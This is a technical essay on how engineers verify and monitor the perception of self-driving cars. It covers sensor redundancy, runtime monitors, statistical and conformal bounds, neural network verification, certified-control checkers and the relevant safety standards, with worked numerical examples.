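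Comparing the companies' crash rates would not yet settle the question, because their cars also differ in software, maps, speed, location and weather, and in whether a human is ready to take over. A fairer test would record drives with every sensor and replay them through two systems, one using only the cameras and the other using all the sensors. Engineers would tune both systems to brake needlessly at the same rate, then count the pedestrians each one detected too late for the car to stop. The test would be informative only if the camera-only system were as good as Tesla's best.

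The most informative number would be how often LiDAR or radar detects, in time, a person the cameras have missed. LiDAR would catch 97% of the camera's misses if errors were independent and occurred at the rates used above, and 88% in the example with partly hidden pedestrians. If the real figure is anywhere near these, leaving out LiDAR is hard to justify on safety grounds. If it is close to zero because both sensors miss the same people, Tesla is right that the extra sensor adds little except conflict.

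## What monitors, statistics and proofs can guarantee

Counting how often LiDAR detects a person the cameras missed gives a rate for the recorded drives. A carmaker also needs to make claims about future drives. A monitor alone can't support such claims, but a statistical bound can if future drives resemble the recorded ones. Proofs can cover more, though for neural networks they still depend on narrow assumptions.

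### Checking a recording and checking live

An offline monitor checks a finished recording, so it can use later frames as well as earlier ones and has no time limit. An online monitor runs during the drive and has only the frames that have arrived so far.

This matters most for rules that begin with "always". An online monitor can report a violation of the one-metre rule at once, but it can never report that the rule holds, because the next frame may break it. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to true and false. Even if a car keeps its distance for its whole working life, the verdict stays "inconclusive". An offline monitor can report that a recording satisfies the rule because the recording has ended.

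A deadline in a rule can also delay the verdict. The crossing rule gives the car three seconds to stop. If the car doesn't brake, an online monitor can't report a violation until the three seconds are up.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes an online monitor for a perception logic closely related to STPL. It stores recent frames in a buffer whose length depends on how many past and later frames the formula refers to. Each later frame the formula needs delays the result by one frame.

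The monitor was tested in the CARLA driving simulator. A YOLO network detected objects in the camera images, and a tracker assigned them identifiers. In one scenario a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crosses. A consistency rule requires every object that scores above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image to have appeared in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. A smoothness rule requires each object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%. The table gives the average time needed to check one frame.

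| Average number of objects | Consistency rule | Smoothness rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

Even the slowest of these checks uses less than 2% of the time between frames at 30 frames per second. But the times rise steeply with the number of objects. Going from 5 to 10 objects made the consistency rule 39 times slower to check, and a busy street contains far more than 10.

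The paper doesn't report how many violations the monitor found. Both rules also have gaps. The consistency rule flags objects that appear suddenly, so it would raise a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, but no alarm when the detector permanently loses a pedestrian. The smoothness rule, as printed, is satisfied if the previous frame contains any object with a different identifier, so with two people in view, one person's box could jump across the street without a violation.

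### From single detections to whole drives

The most direct way to support a claim about a car's future drives is to test it over many miles. If human drivers have a fatal crash with probability p per mile, the car has to drive about 3/p miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is lower. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) puts this distance at 275 million miles and points out that any change to the code invalidates the evidence.

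Engineers need much less data if they measure the detector alone and then calculate how its errors affect the drive. They can record the detector's errors in a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often it gives each possible answer for each true class. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) combines such matrices with a model of the car to compute the probability that the car satisfies a temporal-logic formula. It uses matrices that vary with distance, and its example is a car approaching a pedestrian.

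In a small example with invented numbers, a person is standing on a crossing, and the detector produces one result at each of three distances.

| Distance | "Pedestrian" | "Other object" | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 25 m | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 20 m | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The car drives at 10 m/s, needs 16 metres to stop and brakes as soon as the answer is "pedestrian". These facts define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A state consists of the car's distance and whether it is braking. From "30 metres, driving", the chain moves to "braking" with probability 0.8 and to "25 metres, driving" with probability 0.2. In general, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

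P(s → s′) is the sum of P(answer | true class, distance) over all answers that make the controller take the car from s to s′.

The car breaks the rule "always, the car is not on the crossing while the person is" only if all three answers are wrong. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the car satisfies the rule with probability 99.9%. For larger chains, a program called a probabilistic model checker does the calculation.

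Now suppose the controller waits for two "pedestrian" answers in a row, to avoid needless braking. The detector then has to be right at 25 metres and at one or both of the other distances:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.891, or 89.1%.

With the same detector, the car now fails about 109 times as often. Badithela and colleagues likewise found that the best detector depends heavily on the planning and control software that uses it.

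The model's weak point is its assumption that each answer depends only on the present state. If misses cluster as in the earlier example, where each miss makes the next one 80% likely, the first controller fails with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 instead of 0.001. Engineers can fix this by including the previous answer in the state, but they then need labelled sequences, not just labelled images, to estimate the probabilities.

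### Bounds that engineers can validate

The percentages in a confusion matrix are estimates. If a detector finds the pedestrian in 95 of 100 independent images, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The rate may also change when the car moves to another city.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, deal with both problems. They divide the possible states into tiles and count how often perception gives each reading in each tile. Every count becomes a range of probabilities, and a model checker assumes the worst values in those ranges. The result is a guarantee inside another guarantee:

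P_data[P_run(the rule holds) ≥ 1 − β] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is the chance that a new run satisfies the rule, and the outer one is the chance that the collected data were representative. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, for example, engineers could be 95% confident that at least 90% of runs would satisfy the rule.

For a new environment, the researchers collect fresh data and work out which error rates are now likely. They then calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that these rates lie inside the old ranges, and use it as their confidence that the old bound still applies.

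The method was tested on a simulated robot that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The model had 576 tiles and about 16,000 transitions. In unchanged conditions, the robot succeeded in every test run, but the proven lower bound on its probability of success was only 58%. In one comparison, halving the width of the tiles raised the bound from 3.6% to 99.98%, so a low bound may be due to large tiles rather than unsafe behaviour by the robot.

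Shifting the robot's readings by 2.45 units cut its success rate to about 50%, and 1 − γ fell to zero, compared with between 65% and 78% in unchanged conditions. The check separated these two cases, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly label these as inside or outside the model. Small shifts are the harder test, since a different camera or a rainier city may change a detector's errors without halving its success rate.

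Two details weaken the guarantee. The theorem is for a stricter version of the method than the experiments use. The experiments take the median confidence over all tiles, so nearly half of the tiles may fit the new conditions badly. The printed algorithm also appears to divide the 5% error allowance among the readings within a tile but not among the 576 tiles. If so, the confidence that every range is correct at once may be far below 95%.

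Their other example uses a vision network to locate a toy car that has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. The reported bounds of 99.9% apply when the car starts near the goal at or close to top speed. Peper and colleagues name scale as the main limitation. A street with several pedestrians would need many more tiles than either example.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers can measure how wrong their predictions usually are instead of modelling every state. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) does this for driving rules. Its method estimates whether the car is about to break a rule, which also deals with the delay in online monitoring. The version that uses robustness values directly has four steps.

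1. A program predicts the next few seconds of the drive and computes the robustness value ρ̂ of the predicted trace.
2. Engineers take K recorded drives that they did not use to train the program. For each drive, they subtract the actual value ρ from the predicted one. The difference R = ρ̂ − ρ is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They sort these differences and choose C as the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the failure probability they accept.
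4. In a new drive, the monitor reports ρ̂ − C. The actual robustness value is at least this high with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 99 recorded drives and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest difference. Suppose it is 0.4 metres. If the program predicts that the car will satisfy a clearance rule by 0.7 metres, the guaranteed margin is 0.3 metres. If it predicts 0.2 metres, the margin is −0.2 metres, so the monitor cannot rule out a violation and the car should slow down.

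This holds because, if the new drive comes from the same source as the 99 recorded ones, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability at least 95%. The argument doesn't depend on how the prediction program works, so the program can be a neural network of any size.

The guarantee holds on average over all conditions. If 90% of drives are in dry weather and the rest are in rain, a bound that holds in 98% of dry drives can hold in only 68% of rainy ones and still reach 95% overall. A useful bound with failure probability δ also needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded drives, which is 999 for a failure probability of one in a thousand and 999,999 for one in a million. Frames from the same drive do not count separately, because they resemble one another.

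On a different kind of road, the new drive no longer comes from the same source as the recordings, so the argument fails. If the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the old and new conditions, the guaranteed probability falls from 1 − δ to no less than 1 − δ − ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that leaves 85%. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) enlarges C to allow for a bounded change, but someone still has to know the bound. The monitor can also cause a change itself. If the car slows down whenever the margin is negative, its drives no longer resemble recordings made without that response.

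### Proofs about neural networks

"The network detects every pedestrian" is too imprecise to prove without a description of which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody has a short, explicit description of this kind.

Researchers therefore start from an image whose content they know and prove that the network's answer stays the same under a bounded set of changes. A common choice lets every pixel value change by up to ε:

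for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, f(x′) = f(x),

where f(x) is the network's answer for image x. To cover all these images at once, a verifier passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2p − q), with p between 0.4 and 0.5 and q between 0.2 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 0.8. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues to the final output.

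The computed range may be wider than the true one but never narrower. If all of it is safe, every image in the set is safe. If part of it is unsafe, the result may be "unknown", because that part may lie outside the true range. The opposite approach is falsification, a search for an input that breaks the rule. Like any test, falsification gives no guarantee if it finds no such input, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

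*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool as of September 2026. Its video test used a network that classifies four-frame clips of handwritten digits. Each pixel in each frame could change by up to 3 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. The tool proved that the network's answer would stay the same for seven of ten clips, taking about 36 seconds per clip on average, and could not decide the other three. Four frames last 0.13 seconds at 30 frames per second, so a similar result for pedestrians would cover only a fraction of the time a person takes to cross a road.

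A sampling method based on conformal prediction suits networks too large for exact analysis. For TinyYOLO, a small object detector, it confirmed three properties out of a set of 72, each in about two minutes. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of images drawn from the tested set of changes give an output inside the computed range. This guarantee is weaker than a proof because a harmful image could be in the remaining 0.1%. The tool does not yet handle networks with attention, a mechanism that many recent detectors use to combine information from different parts of their input.

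Two methods certify networks that combine sensors. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that use camera and LiDAR data against rotations and shifts. It runs a detector on many randomly disturbed copies of its input and derives a bound from the combined results. In tests in the CARLA simulator, fusion networks achieved certified scores up to 48% higher than networks with one kind of sensor. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) covers an attacker who changes a limited number of elements, such as pixels, in each input. It takes a vote over many small random samples of the data. Its tests include finding the road in paired colour and depth images. Both guarantees apply only to the combined result of many runs, so a car would have to run the network many times per frame to benefit from them.

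Changing pixels independently is a poor model of movement. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. They divide a scene into parts, such as the two arms of a swinging robot, and compute how each pixel can change as the parts move. They then bound the controller's command and the next state, and repeat the calculation from there.

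The controllers had six layers and used colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The tasks were standard simulations, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Bounding the images for one step took up to 26 seconds, and the bounds became looser with every step. The method also requires separating the scene into parts with known movements, which is easy for a drawn pole but very hard for a street.

### Steering through fog

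Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, apply such a proof to a simulated car. They trained four small networks in CARLA to compute a steering angle directly from a camera image while the car drove at a constant 20 mph. For each of two roads, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, which output max(0, x).

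Allowing every pixel to change enough to turn day into night would include images that no camera could produce. Ghalan and colleagues instead take a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same place and blend them:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has to deal with one unknown number per place, the strength s, instead of thousands of pixels. To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they calculate how far a steady error Δδ pushes the car sideways in T seconds:

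y = v²T²Δδ/(2L),

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. The car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses all of it. They chose T by fitting it to simulated laps on the highway.

The verifier bounds the average steering error over the lap and compares that bound with this tolerance. Excluding clear weather, where there is nothing to prove, its results matched the simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, it did not certify the network even though the simulated car had stayed in its lane. The table shows four cases from the second road, with the average error as a multiple of the tolerance.

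| Training | Condition | Simulated drive | Error at full strength | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | left the lane | 0.69 | 1.01, at 41% strength |
| Clear only | Low sun | left the lane | 0.37 | 1.87, at 60% strength |
| All conditions | Fog | stayed in lane | below 1 | 1.18, with strength varying along the road |
| All conditions | Night | stayed in lane | below 1 | 1.21, with strength varying along the road |

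Ghalan and colleagues interpret the first two rows as failures hidden between the test cases, because a check at full strength would have certified both. But the simulated cars left the lane at full strength, where the computed error was within the tolerance, so a larger error at 41% or 60% strength can't explain why they left. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet tested how the networks drive at those intermediate strengths.

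The average is a more likely cause. An error of 0.84 degrees that lasts 1.85 seconds is enough to take the car out of its lane, but a lap of the second road takes more than four minutes, so the error raises the average by less than 1% of the tolerance. Errors to the left and right also cancel out. Judging single frames was no better, because it rejected networks that drove well. The images are also about 14 metres apart, and the proof does not cover the road between them. The bound on the average is sound, but the only evidence that a network within the bound will stay in its lane is a comparison with a few simulated laps.

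### Small programs that check large ones

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and put a small, formally verified monitor between it and the brakes. But the monitor must also detect what is on the road. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own simplified perception cannot be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent collisions and tolerant enough to avoid needless stops all at once. In snow, for example, it must either treat snowflakes as obstacles or filter them out, and a crude filter may also remove a motorcycle.

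Their solution, certified control, makes the main controller supply the evidence. To keep driving, the controller has to submit a certificate, a selection of LiDAR points that shows the lane is clear. The LiDAR signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can leave points out but can't invent them. The monitor accepts the certificate only if it passes three checks:

- **Distance.** Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
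- **Spread.** The points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from the bottom of the checked area to the top.
- **Density.** The gaps between neighbouring points are below a fixed maximum.

A pulse that returns from 20 metres away has hit nothing on its way there. If pulses returning from at least the stopping distance cover the lane densely enough, any closer obstacle must be small enough to fit between them. If a faulty controller leaves out the points on a real obstacle, the resulting hole fails the density check. A person in a dark coat that reflects no pulses leaves the same kind of hole, so the car stops, whereas an ordinary detector could miss the person because of the missing points.

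The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and the libraries it uses. Jackson and colleagues proved the code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They also tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car. When they used confetti to simulate snow, the monitor accepted a certificate that left out the flakes. When they made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate.

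How much the monitor can guarantee depends on the size of the gaps between LiDAR points. With the nuScenes LiDAR described earlier, neighbouring points at 16 metres are about 36 centimetres apart vertically and 9 centimetres horizontally. A standing child can't fit between them, but a person lying on the road might. The check can also miss thin poles and slanting objects, and the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The certificate covers only what is in the lane now, not a child about to run into it from the pavement. On an open road, a pulse that hits nothing returns no point, so the checks as described could reject an empty lane.

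Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, take the route that Jackson and colleagues reject and verify a simple detector. It uses a conventional LiDAR algorithm without a neural network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) summarises the result as a condition on an obstacle's height y and distance x. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect the obstacle if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. The condition leads directly to a safe speed. The next table assumes k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, together with the 0.6-second delay and 5 m/s² of braking from the first worked example.

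| Height of the obstacle | Detection guaranteed within | Highest speed that still allows a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m | 70 m | 53 mph |
| 1.0 m | 35 m | 36 mph |
| 0.4 m | 5 m | 10 mph |

The detection distance was an assumption in the first worked example, but here it follows from the sensor and the algorithm. Among these methods, this one therefore links LiDAR detection to braking most completely. *Perception Simplex* uses it to build a safety layer that runs alongside the car's neural networks and stops the car when they miss an obstacle that matters for safety.

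The layer covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and it can respond only by bringing the vehicle to a full stop. The objection about snow still applies, because the bound guarantees that the algorithm detects real obstacles but not that it ignores everything else.

### When one network does everything

Many perception rules need a list of objects. A network that turns camera images directly into steering may not produce one. A monitor then cannot check whether an object's class changes, whether its track ends or whether a camera detection agrees with LiDAR. Even a perfect record of the steering would not show whether the network missed a pedestrian or detected her but planned badly.

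Engineers can still check rules on behaviour, such as the one-metre rule or RSS, in a simulator or on a test track without knowing anything about the network. On the road, the monitor needs its own measurements of other road users. The safety layer in *Perception Simplex* gets these from LiDAR points.

Jackson and colleagues consider end-to-end networks a poor fit for certified control, because they want a controller whose design a logical argument can justify. But the monitor only checks the certificate, so a separate program could select the LiDAR points for whatever path the network proposes. The resulting certificate would show that the path is currently clear, but not that the network will give way to someone waiting at a crossing.

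Ghalan and colleagues note that some end-to-end systems still produce object lists or maps at intermediate stages. Engineers can apply perception rules to those outputs, but the final steering does not have to depend on them. A network could list a pedestrian correctly and still steer as if she were not there. Keeping an independent conventional chain as a check avoids this problem but requires running two systems, as in the production computer that Saito and colleagues describe.

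### What the standards ask for

None of the main standards requires a temporal-logic formula or a proof about a neural network. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't detect a dark coat at night. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk, and look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't set a general limit on missed pedestrians.

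UL 4600, whose current edition dates from 2023, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for every claim. The standard covers the vehicle's whole life, so the developer has to keep checking the argument against what happens on the road. It doesn't prescribe methods, so a monitor's results, a conformal bound or a verified checker could all serve as evidence, provided that the argument states their assumptions. Ghalan and colleagues likewise say that their certificates can support a safety case but do not amount to approval for a car to drive on the road.

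UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, comes closer to a formal requirement. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. This is the stopping calculation from the first worked example, with a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, which is only about seven frames at ten frames per second.

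The United States does not apply Regulation 157, and the regulation does not cover taxis on city streets. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, with adoption planned for June 2026. The draft relies mainly on a safety case, tests, audits of the manufacturer, and reports from cars in use.
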